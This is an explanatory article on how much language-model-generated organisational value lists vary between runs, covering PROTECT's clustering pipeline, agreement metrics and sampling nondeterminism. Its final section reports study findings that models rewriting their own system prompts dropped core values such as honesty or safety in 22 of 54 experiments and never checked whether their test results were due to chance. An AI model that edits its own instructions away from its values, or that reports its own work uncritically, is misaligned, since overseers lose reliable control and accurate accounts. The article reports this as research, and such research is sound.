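# Instability of value lists generated by language models

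## What a model-generated value list is and how one is produced

A model-generated value list is a set of named values that a large language model writes for an organisation. Each value usually has a short definition, and the list is sometimes ranked. Organisations and researchers use these lists as the standard for instructing, training or grading AI systems. A model can return a different list each time someone asks for one, so it matters how much of any single list comes from the organisation and how much from the method used to obtain it.

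The need for a value list usually arises when an organisation such as a hospital, bank or public office gives its staff or customers a chatbot. The organisation's policies determine what the chatbot may tell them, but policies alone can be hard to apply. *Beyond Single-Policy* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) built 30 simulated companies, each with its own policies, and found that nine models mishandled 33.1% of the requests to which several policies applied at once. Someone therefore wants a shorter statement of what the organisation cares about, which a language model can write in seconds.

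AI developers have a version of the same task. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, publishes a constitution, a document of written principles that it uses in training. *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations* (Liu, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) defines a simple alignment target as a list of values and derives one from that constitution. The researchers began with an earlier breakdown of the document into 211 single values. A language model filtered out values that were too vague or too hard to test in one episode, and the researchers then reviewed the rest by hand and removed duplicates, leaving 66. These steps removed more than two thirds of the values, so the length of the final list depends a good deal on how it was filtered.

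### Stated, enacted and generated values

Management researchers have long distinguished the values an organisation announces from the values found inside it. Bourne and Jenkins (2013), in *Organizational Values*, describe four forms: espoused values, which senior managers declare; attributed values, which members ascribe to the organisation; shared values, which members hold in common; and aspirational values, which members think the organisation ought to have. For anyone writing a target, the most important gap is between the values an organisation states and those its people act on.

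More than 80% of nearly 700 large companies published an official set of values, according to MIT Sloan Management Review's *When It Comes to Culture, Does Your Company Walk the Talk?* For *Mapping Espoused Organizational Values*, Bourne, Jenkins and Parry (2017) collected 3,112 value items from the websites of 554 British and American organisations, an average of 5.6 each. Three coders separately sorted the items under common labels, so that "one team" and "working together" both became teamwork, then discussed their differences and ended with 85 labels. Bourne, Jenkins and Parry also warn that managers consider outsiders' expectations when choosing public values, which can leave the list "somewhat sanitized". They cite Enron, the American energy company whose daily operations contradicted its stated values of respect, integrity, communications and excellence.

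An organisation's values in action have to be inferred from its conduct. In *Whose Alignment?*, Weller and Barkett (2026) fitted a statistical model to an organisation's past decisions to estimate how much weight each fact about a case had carried. In a set of historical German consumer-credit decisions, personal status and sex had a relative weight of 0.16 and foreign-worker status 0.13, compared with 0.17 for length of employment and 0.16 for housing. A bank would be very unlikely to include the weight it gave to foreign-worker status in a published statement of its values. Weller and Barkett also point out that much of an organisation's knowledge is tacit, embedded in practice and professional judgement, and a model that works from documents gets only the part that somebody wrote down. Their evidence concerns decisions, not value lists, but it shows how far a faithful summary of an organisation's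 documents could be from its conduct.

A value list written by a model differs from both a declaration by the managers and a record of behaviour, though text of both kinds may have gone into it. In *Bottom-Up and Top-Down Analysis of Values, Agendas, and Observations in Corpora*, Friedman, Benkler and colleagues (2024) trained language models to extract value statements from texts. They note that models do not "hold" values in the psychological sense that people do. They advise treating the extracted values as plausible implications rather than attributing them to the text's author.

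In their validation study, two judges did no better than chance at telling apart themes that people and machines had extracted from the same texts. The test was small (32 held-out examples), and the themes were full statements such as "Hospitals in urban areas are corrupt", not named values. Still, if a machine's extraction reads as well as a person's, readers can infer very little from a sensible-looking list about whether a second request would have produced a different list that also looked sensible.

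*Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) raises a more basic problem with stating values as bare text. A word such as "helpful" in a corporate mission statement or a list of AI principles comes with no explanation of what helpfulness involves or how it relates to avoiding harm. The paper also observes that when people work out a specification in long exchanges with an AI system, it becomes hard to separate the preferences they would have reported unprompted from the suggestions they simply accepted. Likewise, a manager's approval of a generated list that includes "proactivity" is weak evidence that anyone in the organisation had it in mind beforehand.

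### How a model writes the list

A language model produces text one piece at a time, each piece being a word or a fragment of a word. It takes the prompt, which is the request together with any documents attached to it, and calculates a probability for every piece in its vocabulary as the next one. The software picks one piece and adds it to the text, and the model then calculates again from the longer text. For a prompt *x* and an answer made of pieces *w*₁ to *w*ₙ, the probability of the whole answer is

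P(*w*₁, …, *w*ₙ | *x*) = P(*w*₁ | *x*) × P(*w*₂ | *x*, *w*₁) × … × P(*w*ₙ | *x*, *w*₁, …, *w*ₙ₋₁).

Each value depends on the prompt and on the values already written. No separate step fixes the full list before the writing starts.

Language models commonly pick the next piece of text by greedy decoding or by sampling. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable piece, so in principle the same prompt gives the same answer. Sampling draws a piece at random according to the probabilities, often after discarding the least likely ones, and a setting called temperature controls how often less probable pieces are chosen. A run is one request to one model, together with the answer it returns.

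Suppose that, when sampled, a model opens its list with Integrity 60% of the time, Accountability 30% and Respect 10%. The chance that two runs open with the same value is 0.6² + 0.3² + 0.1² = 0.46, so they start differently more often than not, even though Integrity is the most likely first item. The difference can then spread, because everything after the first item is conditional on it. A list that opens with Integrity may be less likely to include Honesty later.

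### PROTECT, step by step

Published value lists seldom come with a full account of how they were produced. *PROTECT*, by three Microsoft researchers (Mittal, Nagaralu and Dandapat, 2025), is an exception. The researchers wanted values for workplaces in general, with an emphasis on compliance with company security policy, so their list does not describe any particular company. Their method sends a series of requests to OpenAI's language model GPT-4, groups the answers by similarity, and then asks GPT-4 for the final names.

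To collect raw values, the researchers used existing value systems as seeds. Two came from psychology (Schwartz's theory of basic human values and Rokeach's value survey), and others came from datasets for AI safety research, including BeaverTails and SafetyBench. The researchers gave GPT-4 each system in a separate request, and it wrote a corresponding set of workplace values with definitions. In another request, they supplied policy settings and rules from Purview, Microsoft's product for governing data. In one more, they supplied no source, and GPT-4 wrote values from what it had learned in training.

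Each of these requests could have returned a different answer. The request without a source looks the most likely to vary, since no document constrains the answer, but the paper does not report how many values each request contributed, so readers cannot tell how much of the final list came from it.

The researchers pooled all the values and kept only their definitions. They used FastText to convert each definition into a vector, a list of numbers based on whole words and the letter sequences inside them. They measured the distance between two vectors *u* and *v* as the cosine distance, 1 − (*u* · *v*) / (‖*u*‖ ‖*v*‖), which is small when the vectors point in nearly the same direction.

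Given the same definitions and the same version of FastText, this calculation returns the same numbers every time, so it adds no randomness beyond what the GPT-4 runs introduced. It does not use the names, so two entries called Integrity can end up apart if one definition emphasizes honesty and the other emphasizes following security rules.

Similar wording may not be a good reason to merge two values. In their work on Anthropic's constitution, Liu and colleagues trained models on single values and measured how each training run changed behaviour on the others. Similarity between the written descriptions of two values barely predicted the effect, with a rank correlation of 0.05. The best measures, which used the model's internal activity while it applied the values in context, reached 0.45. The study compared descriptions with a different program from FastText, so the 0.05 figure does not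 carry over directly. But it suggests that training on two values with near-identical definitions can change a model's behaviour in different ways, and merging the values because their definitions are similar would hide this difference.

**Clustering.** The method then groups the definitions from the bottom up. Every definition starts as its own cluster, and at each step the algorithm joins the two clusters whose merger adds least to the spread inside clusters. Under this rule, known as Ward's method, joining clusters A and B costs

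(*n*_A *n*_B / (*n*_A + *n*_B)) × ‖*m*_A − *m*_B‖²,

where *n* is the number of definitions in a cluster and *m* is their average vector. The outcome is a tree, and cutting the tree at different heights gives different numbers of clusters. This step is also deterministic. It never undoes a merger, though, so one reworded definition that changes an early pairing can change the groups above it.

Mittal and colleagues used two statistics to choose the number of clusters. The silhouette score compares each definition's average distance *a* to the other members of its own cluster with its average distance *b* to the members of the nearest other cluster: *s* = (*b* − *a*) / max(*a*, *b*). A score near 1 means the definition is much closer to its own cluster than to any other, and a negative score means it is closer to another cluster. The average score was highest at 21 clusters. The gap statistic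 compares the spread inside the clusters, *W*ₖ, with the spread expected in random data without real groups: Gap(*k*) = E[log *W*ₖ for random data] − log *W*ₖ. It also supported 21 clusters.

The choice of 21 clusters is uncertain. The paper describes the gap curve both as peaking at 21 and as rising more slowly afterwards, which leaves some judgement about where it flattens. The published algorithm has no rule for cases where the two statistics disagree. More importantly, both statistics describe one particular pool of definitions. A fresh set of GPT-4 answers could have put the best cut at 19 or 24, which would have changed the length of the list before GPT-4 had named anything. The gap statistic also relies on randomly generated comparison data, so where several numbers of clusters score almost equally well, the selected number could change even for the same pool.

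**Naming the clusters.** The method joined the definitions in each cluster, and GPT-4 wrote a one-word name and a combined definition. Because this step runs the model again, the name can change even when the definitions in the cluster don't. For example, a cluster about protecting information could be named Privacy, Confidentiality or Discretion.

The table gives seven of the 21 values, with the definitions condensed.

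| Value | Definition |
| --- | --- |
| Integrity | Following moral and ethical principles, with honesty and transparency |
| Accountability | Taking responsibility for one's actions and their outcomes |
| Privacy | Safeguarding confidential information and personal data |
| Confidentiality | Protecting sensitive information from unauthorised access |
| Adaptability | Openness to feedback, change and new challenges |
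| Flexibility | The ability to adjust to new conditions and challenges |
| Calmness | Staying calm and tolerant under stress |

The other fourteen are Compliance, Innovation, Teamwork, Respect, Transparency, Proactivity, Resourcefulness, Leadership, Competence, Communication, Reliability, Empathy, Resilience and Diligence. The researchers do not present this order as a ranking.

Privacy and Confidentiality cover almost the same ground, as do Adaptability and Flexibility. Pairs like these are the most likely to be lost if the process is repeated, since one extra merger would turn two values into one. The list also differs from those that organisations publish. It is nearly four times as long as the average statement in the survey by Bourne and colleagues, and it has no entry for customers, sustainability or social responsibility, all of which appear among their 85 labels. The emphasis on employees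 and security probably explains much of the difference.

Mittal and colleagues publish one list from one pass through the procedure and report no repeated generation, so readers cannot tell from the paper whether a second pass would return 21 values, or the same 21. They acknowledge that they have not tested how swapping individual values would affect later results. By comparison, the older survey's three coders worked independently and reached agreement levels of 0.85 in the first round. They were sorting existing phrases, which is easier than composing a list, but the figure does indicate how often another coder would have made the same choice.

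### IBM's method, which writes no list

IBM researchers tried to align a model with an organisation's values without writing those values down (Padhi, Ramamurthy and colleagues, 2024, *Value Alignment from Unstructured Text*). They started from IBM's Business Conduct Guidelines, a 46-page public document on matters such as conflicts of interest and harassment. A parsing tool split the document into 78 chunks, which a larger "teacher" model (Mixtral-8x7B-Instruct) used to write two kinds of training material for a smaller model (Mistral-7B-Instruct).

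For the first kind, the teacher wrote questions about situations covered in a chunk and answered them from that chunk. For the second, it picked out the chunks that contained information about values and wrote a question for each, with one answer that was faithful to the text and one that contradicted it. After filtering, about 123,000 examples of the first kind and 164,000 of the second remained. The smaller model first learned to give the answers in the first set, then to prefer the faithful answers in the second.

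On average, another language model serving as judge preferred the resulting system in 61.5% of pairwise comparisons with the alternatives. A version trained on the raw text that also looked up passages when answering was preferred in 52.4%. The researchers ran no human evaluation.

Chance enters the two methods at different stages. Padhi and colleagues used sampling to generate a varied first set of questions, and greedy decoding to keep the answers to them close to the text. Repeating the process would produce different questions, but each question is a tiny part of the training material, whereas in PROTECT a single merger of clusters can remove a named value. However, the IBM system doesn't provide a list of values that a manager could read and object to. A written list can be inspected, which also makes its instability easier to see.

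### Four sources of change

Even if an organisation does not change, four things can alter the list of values that a model writes for it. One is the sample, the particular words drawn in one run, which can differ even when the request is identical. Another is the wording of the request, because the probability of every word depends on the prompt. PROTECT's prompts ask about security compliance, and even the definition of Calmness mentions it.

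The choice of model matters because different models assign different probabilities to the same words. Weller and Barkett found that ten models differed widely in how closely their weighing of facts matched that of the European Court of Human Rights, with scores from −0.21 to 0.84, where 1 is a perfect match. That result concerns legal decisions, and value lists may vary less or more. It can also be unclear which model was used. The PROTECT paper names GPT-4 as its generator but cites the documentation for GPT-4o, a later model, so anyone repeating the work would have to guess between them.

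The order of the source documents is the least obvious of the four. PROTECT limits the effect of order by giving each value system a separate request, but the policy settings share one prompt, and GPT-4 receives the definitions in each cluster in some sequence. IBM's method avoids the problem when generating training material because it processes one chunk at a time. The problem reappeared in the evaluation, where a judge model compared answers from two versions of the system that used retrieved passages, and the answer shown first won about 53% of the time.

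## How to measure whether two value lists agree

Two value lists can contain the same values in a different order, put the same value first but share little else, or use the same names with different meanings. A single percentage for agreement doesn't distinguish these cases. An organisation that trains a chatbot on every value in a list cares most about which values appear, while one that tells the chatbot to follow the higher-ranked value whenever two conflict also cares about the order.

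The usual measures come from research on search engines and machine learning, where people compare search results or sets of variables rather than value lists. An invented example shows how they behave. A bank asks a model twice for its five most important values, in order, and gets these answers:

| Rank | List A | List B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Integrity | Accountability |
| 2 | Accountability | Honesty |
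| 3 | Transparency | Transparency |
| 4 | Innovation | Privacy |
| 5 | Respect | Respect |

### Membership, order and first place

The Jaccard index treats the lists as sets. It divides the number of values on both lists by the number of distinct values in the two together:

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|.

If only identical names count as matches, the lists share three of seven distinct names (Accountability, Transparency and Respect), so J = 3/7 ≈ 0.43. The index ignores the order of the values. It can also seem lower than expected, since each list shares 60% of its values with the other.

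Rank-biased overlap (RBO) takes order into account. Webber, Moffat and Zobel (2010), in *A Similarity Measure for Indefinite Rankings*, introduced it for ranked lists that may be incomplete or have only some members in common. The calculation moves down both lists together. At each depth *d*, the agreement *a*_d is the number of items that appear in the top *d* of both lists, divided by *d*. For the bank's lists the agreements are 0, 1/2, 2/3, 2/4 and 3/5. RBO is a weighted average of them:

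RBO = (1 − *p*) × Σ *a*_d *p*^(*d*−1), summed over every depth from 1 to infinity.

The number *p*, between 0 and 1, sets how quickly the weights fall with depth. At *p* = 0.7, the agreement at depths 1, 2 and 3 has weights of 0.30, 0.21 and 0.147.

Real lists end, so something has to stand in for the rest of the sum. The extrapolated version, which Corsi and Urbano (2024), in *The Treatment of Ties in Rank-Biased Overlap*, set out in detail, assumes that the agreement at the last depth *n* continues forever. For two lists of equal length,

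RBO_ext = (1 − *p*) × Σ *a*_d *p*^(*d*−1) (for *d* = 1 to *n*) + *a*_n *p*ⁿ.

The five depths contribute 0.298 and the extrapolated tail adds 0.6 × 0.7⁵ = 0.101, for a score of about 0.40.

A list of five values may be complete, leaving nothing to extrapolate. In that case the last term is a convention that lets two identical lists score 1 instead of 0.83. This term carries more weight as *p* rises, from 17% at *p* = 0.7 to 59% at *p* = 0.9, one of the settings Corsi and Urbano used for search results that averaged 978 documents. The bank's lists would score 0.53 at 0.9 instead of 0.40, so an RBO score is hard to interpret without its *p*. If the lists were the top five of longer rankings, the unseen entries could put the true score at *p* = 0.7 anywhere from 0.36 to 0.46.

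RBO also requires ranked lists, but models often return values as unranked bullet points. Sorting these lists alphabetically before comparing them creates agreement that the model never produced. Corsi and Urbano found this effect in search results, where breaking ties by document number inflated RBO because it put tied documents in the same order on both lists. They give versions of RBO that handle ties directly, including one that averages the agreement over every possible order of the tied items. For a wholly unranked list, the Jaccard index is enough.

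Kendall's tau measures order alone. It takes the *n* values that appear on both lists and looks at every pair of them. If *C* pairs come in the same order on both lists and *D* pairs come in opposite orders,

τ = (*C* − *D*) / (*n*(*n* − 1)/2).

Tau runs from −1 for reversed orders to 1 for identical ones. Accountability, Transparency and Respect come in the same order on both of the bank's lists, so τ = 1. This score leaves out four of the seven names, including the value that list A ranks first. It's also weak evidence, because two random orderings of three items would match one time in six. Tau is undefined when the lists share fewer than two values.

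Rank-one agreement is 1 if both lists put the same value first and 0 otherwise. Here it is 0. It is the simplest measure and often the most relevant, since a reader of a ranked list is likely to remember what came first. But it ignores everything below the first value, so two lists that differ only by a swap of their top two values score 0, the same as two lists with nothing in common. The other measures can't replace it, though. *Ask Again* (Busch-Geertsema, Selby and Vollmer, 2026), a large study of answer lists from AI search tools, reports that 8.1% of pairs with exactly the same items had different first items, even though the Jaccard index for each of those pairs was 1.

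### Matching rules

To use any of the four measures, a researcher must decide whether Honesty and Integrity are the same value. If they are, the bank's lists share four of six distinct values, the Jaccard index rises to 0.67, and RBO rises to about 0.63. Tau falls from 1 to 0.67, because Integrity now counts as a shared value and the lists place it on opposite sides of Accountability. This one decision therefore makes the lists agree more by the Jaccard index and RBO but less by tau.

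Counting only exact name matches gives everyone the same result, but it treats every synonym as a disagreement. Feature selection, the choice of a small set of input variables for a predictive model, has the same problem. In *Adjusted Measures for Feature Selection Stability for Data Sets with Similar Features*, Bommert and Rahnenführer (2020) point out that most stability measures treat two almost identical variables as different if their labels differ. They argue that a method which alternates between such variables is stable, since it keeps selecting the same information. This argument applies to value lists only where the organisation would accept either word. Similar wording alone is weak evidence that two values are interchangeable, as Liu and colleagues' results showed.

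Human judges can read the definitions and consider what a bank would mean by each word, but they are slow and disagree about borderline cases. One judge may treat honesty as part of integrity, while another separates the two because integrity can also mean refusing a bribe. The three coders who sorted companies' published values settled their differences by discussion.

A cheaper option is to compare the definitions as vectors (embeddings), as PROTECT does, and count two values as the same when their cosine similarity exceeds a threshold. Jain, Suh and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-LLM Thematic Analysis with Dual Reliability Metrics*, did this with themes that language models had extracted from an interview with a therapist. They grouped themes whose similarity was above 0.70 but gave no error rate for that threshold, so readers can't tell how many of the groups a person would have accepted.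 For custom output formats with many themes, their software compares character strings instead, so the rule can change with the length of the answer.

Embeddings depend heavily on subject matter. "Share information openly with customers" and "share customer information only with permission" could have very similar vectors, although chatbots trained on each would behave quite differently. Grouping can also create chains. If Honesty is just close enough to Integrity to be linked, and Integrity to Reliability, a program that follows the links will put Honesty and Reliability in one group even when they are far apart.

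Another language model can judge whether two labels name the same item. Busch-Geertsema and colleagues had OpenAI's gpt-4.1-mini merge different names for the same item, in batches of up to 120 labels at temperature 0. Two people then checked 180 of the resulting lists against the original answers. They found no errors in the first items, and errors affecting the full ordered list in 1.1% of cases. Missed mergers make runs look less alike, and wrong mergers make them look more alike. The low error rate may not carry over to values, because there may be no right answer to whether Honesty and Integrity are the same item, as there usually is for two spellings of a sport or a product.

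The two people who checked the lists agreed on 178 of 180, but one of them had marked every list as correct. Cohen's kappa, which discounts the agreement expected by chance, was therefore 0. The high raw agreement is weak evidence that the check was reliable, because when errors are rare, an annotator who marks everything as correct will still agree with a careful one on most lists.

Under any matching rule, each value should match at most one value on the other list. Otherwise Honesty, Truthfulness and Candour on one list could all match Integrity on the other and count as three matches. Bommert and Rahnenführer show that an earlier measure could give its maximum score to two sets of very different sizes with no item in common, as long as every item in each had a similar one in the other. They fix this by linking every pair of sufficiently similar items, then choosing the largest possible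 set of links in which no item appears twice. A faster version matches the most similar pair first, removes both items and repeats.

### The same name with different definitions

Matching values by exact name can also count two different values as one. For example, list A might define Transparency as telling customers about fees and risks, while list B defines it as letting managers see what employees are doing. A chatbot built on list A would explain an overdraft charge in full, while one built on list B might report an employee's private question to a supervisor. The table shows how the scores change with each decision, using *p* = 0.7 for RBO.

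| Decision | Shared values | Jaccard | RBO | Tau | Rank-one |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Exact names only | 3 of 7 | 0.43 | 0.40 | 1 | 0 |
| Honesty counts as Integrity | 4 of 6 | 0.67 | 0.63 | 0.67 | 0 |
| The two Transparencies differ | 2 of 8 | 0.25 | 0.28 | 1 | 0 |
| Both changes | 3 of 7 | 0.43 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0 |

The top and bottom rows have the same Jaccard index, although each has a different set of three shared values. Exact matching missed one real match and accepted one false match, and the errors cancelled out.

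Definitions can also overlap without being equivalent. PROTECT's definition of Integrity mentions both honesty and transparency, so under that definition, Integrity on list A covers two separate entries on list B. A rule that matches entries one to one can't fully represent this. The simplest remedy is to report agreement on definitions separately, for example by stating that two of the three shared names had the same meaning.

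A change in a value's definition can affect much of the data built from the list. According to *VIAS* (2026), a paper on steering models towards organisational values, PROTECT's 21 values led to 15,000 training scenarios and 3,200 test scenarios, each tagged with the relevant values. If the definition of Transparency changed but its name did not, the tag would belong on different scenarios, and comparing names would not reveal the change.

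### Why similar text is not enough

Some studies skip the matching and report how similar the answers are as text. Jain and colleagues ran their interview six times on each of three models and reported average cosine similarities of 92% to 95%, which they describe as strong convergence. But only one of their 15 consensus themes appeared in all six runs of its model, and five appeared in just three, the minimum for inclusion.

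Answers can be highly similar even when some omit themes, because they all describe the same interview in the same professional vocabulary. The same would happen with the bank's lists. Innovation and Privacy are different values, but a paragraph defining either one for a bank will mention customers, trust and responsible conduct. The average similarity between such paragraphs can stay high even when some values appear in one list and not in another.

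The study's figures are also hard to reconcile. The reported average for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro is 95.3%, but the paper's own chart shows most pairs of its runs between 0.78 and 0.91. The paper also reports a kappa of 0.907 for the presence or absence of themes in Gemini's runs. Yet none of Gemini's six consensus themes appeared in every run, and their published frequencies imply that two runs agreed on whether a given theme was present only half the time on average. The high kappa must have been calculated from some other count. The study covers only one transcript, so its numbers would be a poor guide to value lists in any case, but it shows that a similarity score can easily make lists look more consistent than they are.

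### What chance alone would produce

Two lists of corporate values can overlap by chance, so a score needs a baseline. Nogueira, Sechidis and Brown (2018) show in *On the Stability of Feature Selection Algorithms* that the Jaccard index does not correct for chance and therefore tends to rise with the length of the lists. Two lists of five values drawn at random from a pool of 21 share 1.2 values on average, which corresponds to a Jaccard index of about 0.14. Two random lists of 15 from the same pool share 10.7 on average, which corresponds to about 0.56, a higher score than the bank's lists received.

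Kuncheva, in *A Stability Index for Feature Selection*, proposed an index with such a correction for lists of equal length. Bommert and Rahnenführer use a form that also covers unequal lengths. For lists of *m* and *n* values that share *o* of them, drawn from a pool of *t* possible values, it is

(*o* − *mn*/*t*) / (√(*mn*) − *mn*/*t*).

The term *mn*/*t* is the expected overlap of two random lists, so the index is 0 on average for random lists and 1 for identical ones. With exact name matching and a pool of 21, the bank's lists score 0.48.

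The score depends on the size of the pool, which nobody knows. With 85 possible values, the number of labels in the survey of company websites, the score would be 0.58, which is intermediate to good on the scale that Nogueira and colleagues borrow from research on agreement between raters. With ten, it would be 0.20, which is poor. A pool of only the seven names on the two lists gives −0.40, because two lists of five drawn from seven names must share at least three. Taking the pool from the lists themselves is therefore a bad idea when comparing only a few lists.

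Assuming that every value is equally likely is also unrealistic. A model is far more likely to write Integrity than Calmness, whatever the organisation, so its lists overlap more than uniform draws would. A stricter baseline is the agreement with lists that the same model writes for other organisations. If the bank's lists share three values with each other, and also share three with lists for a hospital and a shipping company, the agreement reflects the model's general idea of corporate values and is no evidence about the bank. The same comparison works for RBO, rank-one agreement and text similarity, which have no obvious pool of values to draw from.

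The baseline must use the same matching rule as the main comparison, because a loose rule that merges Honesty, Integrity and Transparency also raises the overlap between unrelated lists. Since no simple formula covers this case, Bommert and Rahnenführer estimate the chance level by drawing many random pairs of sets, applying the matching rule to each pair and averaging the results.

### A procedure

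1. Write down the matching rule before generating any lists, along with the similarity threshold if there is one, the value of *p* and the baseline. Nogueira and colleagues counted at least 15 measures of stability in the literature and warn that so much choice can draw researchers towards the one that makes their method look most stable. A threshold chosen after seeing the scores invites the same problem.
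2. Apply the rule to names and definitions together, allowing each value at most one match. Keep a record of every merger so that someone else can reverse it.
3. Have at least two people check a sample without knowing which model or prompt produced each list. The sample should include pairs that the rule kept apart as well as pairs it merged, with extra cases near the threshold. A clean result has limits: no errors in a random sample of 180 lists is still compatible with a true error rate of about 1.7%.
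4. Report the measures separately, each with its baseline. Busch-Geertsema and colleagues recommend reporting how often each item appears and how often it comes first, with a separate margin of uncertainty for each. For the bank's two lists, a report would state that they share three of seven names, that the shared names come in the same order, that the first values differ, and that the definitions of Transparency conflict. It would also give the scores with Honesty counted as Integrity, because reasonable people could decide that either way.

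## Repeating the same request: sampling and temperature

The simplest test of a value list is to send the same request to the same model again and compare the answers. *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (2026) uses the term sampling stability for how well such repeats agree, and perturbation stability for how well answers agree when irrelevant details of the prompt change. Researchers have to measure sampling stability first because it is the baseline for judging perturbation stability. If two runs of an identical request have a Jaccard index of 0.6, and a reworded request also scores 0.6 against the original, the rewording had no measurable effect.

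Each repeat needs a fresh conversation, because the model can copy the earlier list if it is still in the context.

### What temperature does

A language model gives every possible next piece of text a raw score, and the software converts the scores into probabilities. Temperature, *T*, enters at this step. For a piece *i* with score *z*ᵢ,

P_T(*i*) = exp(*z*ᵢ / *T*) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ / *T*).

A low temperature widens the differences between scores, which makes the most likely piece more probable, while a high temperature narrows those differences. In an example from *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026), a customer-service system has four possible next steps. The most likely one has a probability of 87% at temperature 0.5, 64% at 1 and 45% at 2.

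Anyone who knows the probabilities at temperature 1 can find the others by raising each one to the power 1/*T* and rescaling them to add up to 1. Take the earlier example of a model that opens its list with Integrity 60% of the time, Accountability 30% and Respect 10%, and treat each name as a single piece of text:

| Temperature | Integrity | Accountability | Respect | Chance that two runs open alike |
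| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.2 | 97% | 3% | 0.01% | 94% |
| 0.5 | 78% | 20% | 2% | 65% |
| 1 | 60% | 30% | 10% | 46% |
| 2 | 47% | 33% | 19% | 37% |

If each of the five positions in a list were as uncertain as the first, two runs would match at every position 74% of the time at temperature 0.2, but only 2% of the time at temperature 1. The Jaccard index ignores order, so it would fall more slowly as temperature rises, because two runs could still share most of their values in a different order.

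Lowering the temperature does little when two options are nearly tied. If the model opens with Integrity 40% of the time and Accountability 38%, with many unlikely alternatives making up the rest, a temperature of 0.2 only moves the split to about 56% and 44%.

Low temperatures can leave a lot of variation in practice, too. *Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) reports five runs per query at temperature 0.2 on two models, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3. Both were highly consistent on mathematical problems, but gave inconsistent answers to over half of the queries that asked them to predict the emoji for a tweet. The variation within each query may still be small. If one deviation in five runs counts as inconsistency, a model that gives its most common answer 87% of the time will be inconsistent on about half of its queries. Predicting an emoji is a much smaller task than writing a value list, but both can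 have several reasonable answers.

### How one early word redirects the list

The probability of each piece of text depends on the pieces already chosen. Hydari and Iqbal show how a difference of one piece between two runs can make a customer-service system escalate a complaint in one run instead of looking up the order, after which the two runs continue with different information.

In a value list the effect is usually less dramatic, but it can change entries far from the word that caused it. Suppose a list includes Honesty 20% of the time if it opens with Integrity, 70% if it opens with Accountability, and 50% if it opens with Respect. With the opening probabilities at temperature 1, Honesty has an inclusion frequency of 0.6 × 20% + 0.3 × 70% + 0.1 × 50% = 38%. Whether Honesty appears in a given list therefore depends partly on which value the model sampled first.

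An introductory sentence can have the same kind of effect. If one run begins "The bank has five core values" and another begins "The bank has seven", the second list will probably be longer. Even if its seven values include all five from the first list, the Jaccard index is only 5/7, or about 0.71.

Two lists that start differently can differ in little more than order, or can have substantially different content. Busch-Geertsema and colleagues found that when two answers to the same question had different first items, both lists contained both of those items in 41% of cases. In 23% of cases, neither list contained the other's first item.

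### Why temperature 0 doesn't guarantee the same list

Setting *T* to 0 in the formula would require dividing by zero, so software normally uses greedy decoding instead. This should return the same list every time, but hosted models, which run on a provider's servers, often return different lists even at this setting.

Rounding is part of the reason. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. With three significant figures, (100 + 0.4) + 0.4 gives 100, because each sum is rounded back to 100, but 100 + (0.4 + 0.4) gives 101.

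Rounding makes repeated requests differ only because the server doesn't always add the numbers in the same order. According to *LLM-42* (2026), the order varies because servers save time by processing many users' requests together in batches, and the batch size keeps changing. The routines that run on the graphics processors divide up their additions according to the size of the input, so the same request can produce slightly different scores in different batches. Hydari and Iqbal attribute this account to 2025 work by Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company. The lab found that individual routines can give identical results every time for a fixed batch, while the user still gets different answers because the batch has changed.

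The differences are tiny and usually have no effect. They matter when two pieces are almost equally probable, since a small shift can then change which one is more probable, and the rest of the text depends on that choice. If Integrity and Accountability are that close, the value that comes first on a bank's list could depend on how busy the server was. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) points out that the probabilities themselves change, so results at higher temperatures may also differ.

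According to *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026), providers may also silently release new versions of a model under the same name, which can alter the output even if the user changes nothing. The same paper describes systems with custom routines that return identical output in every batch, so an organisation can remove the batching problem if it runs its own model, but not if it rents one.

Some systems don't let users set the temperature. Busch-Geertsema and colleagues note that OpenAI's gpt-5.2 doesn't accept a temperature setting, and that the public web pages of ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity don't show one. A manager who types a request into one of those pages therefore can't choose or report the temperature.

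Another way to seek identical answers is to fix the seed, the starting number for the random number generator. With the same seed, model, prompt and hardware behaviour, sampling repeats exactly. Hydari and Iqbal add that some commercial services accept a seed and try to reproduce the output but don't guarantee it, because the systems behind them can change.

Even where these controls work, getting the same list each time is weak evidence that the list is well founded. Ten runs at temperature 0 may return identical lists even if Accountability missed first place by a fraction of a percentage point. Greedy decoding also doesn't necessarily find the most probable list. Suppose a model opens with Integrity 40% of the time and Accountability 35%. If its most likely continuation has a probability of 50% after Integrity and 80% after Accountability, the greedy opening has a probability of 0.4 ×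 0.5 = 20%, while the one starting with Accountability has a probability of 0.35 × 0.8 = 28%. An organisation learns more by sampling repeatedly at the setting it intends to use and recording what changes.

### Repeated statements of values

Some of the closest evidence on repeated value lists comes from Stroganov (2026), in *When LLMs Modify Themselves*. He gave six models tools to write and revise their own system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation begins. Every experiment started from an empty prompt at temperature 1, with one of three instructions: to do whatever the model liked, to make itself happier, or to make itself better. Stroganov ran each combination of model and instruction three times, for 54 experiments in total.

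The finished prompts mostly stated the models' own values, so they don't show how consistently a model would describe a bank. Each experiment also involved repeated drafting and testing, which could take 20 or more revisions and so left far more room for divergence than a single request does.

Stroganov sorted the value words in the final prompts into families such as honesty and safety. The average Jaccard index was 0.59 for prompts by the same model and 0.48 for prompts by different models. He describes the comparison in one place as using a model's three runs and in another as using all of its final prompts, so the 0.59 may include prompts written under different instructions. If it does, agreement between true repeats was probably higher.

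The gap of 0.11 is small. Most of the overlap between two prompts by the same model also appeared between prompts by different models, which suggests that it came from a vocabulary that language models share. Only clarity, curiosity and honesty appeared in a majority of every model's nine experiments, and each of these values appeared in only five of the nine for at least one model.

In 22 of the 54 experiments, the model dropped at least one of four core families of values (honesty, helpfulness, safety and acknowledging uncertainty) that an earlier version of its list had contained.

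The models did not account for this kind of variation when they assessed their own work. Stroganov searched 631 of their notes on the self-improvement experiments and found none that treated a test result as possibly due to chance. No model repeated a test to check. Running the request again is therefore a better way to find out whether a value list is reliable than asking the model.

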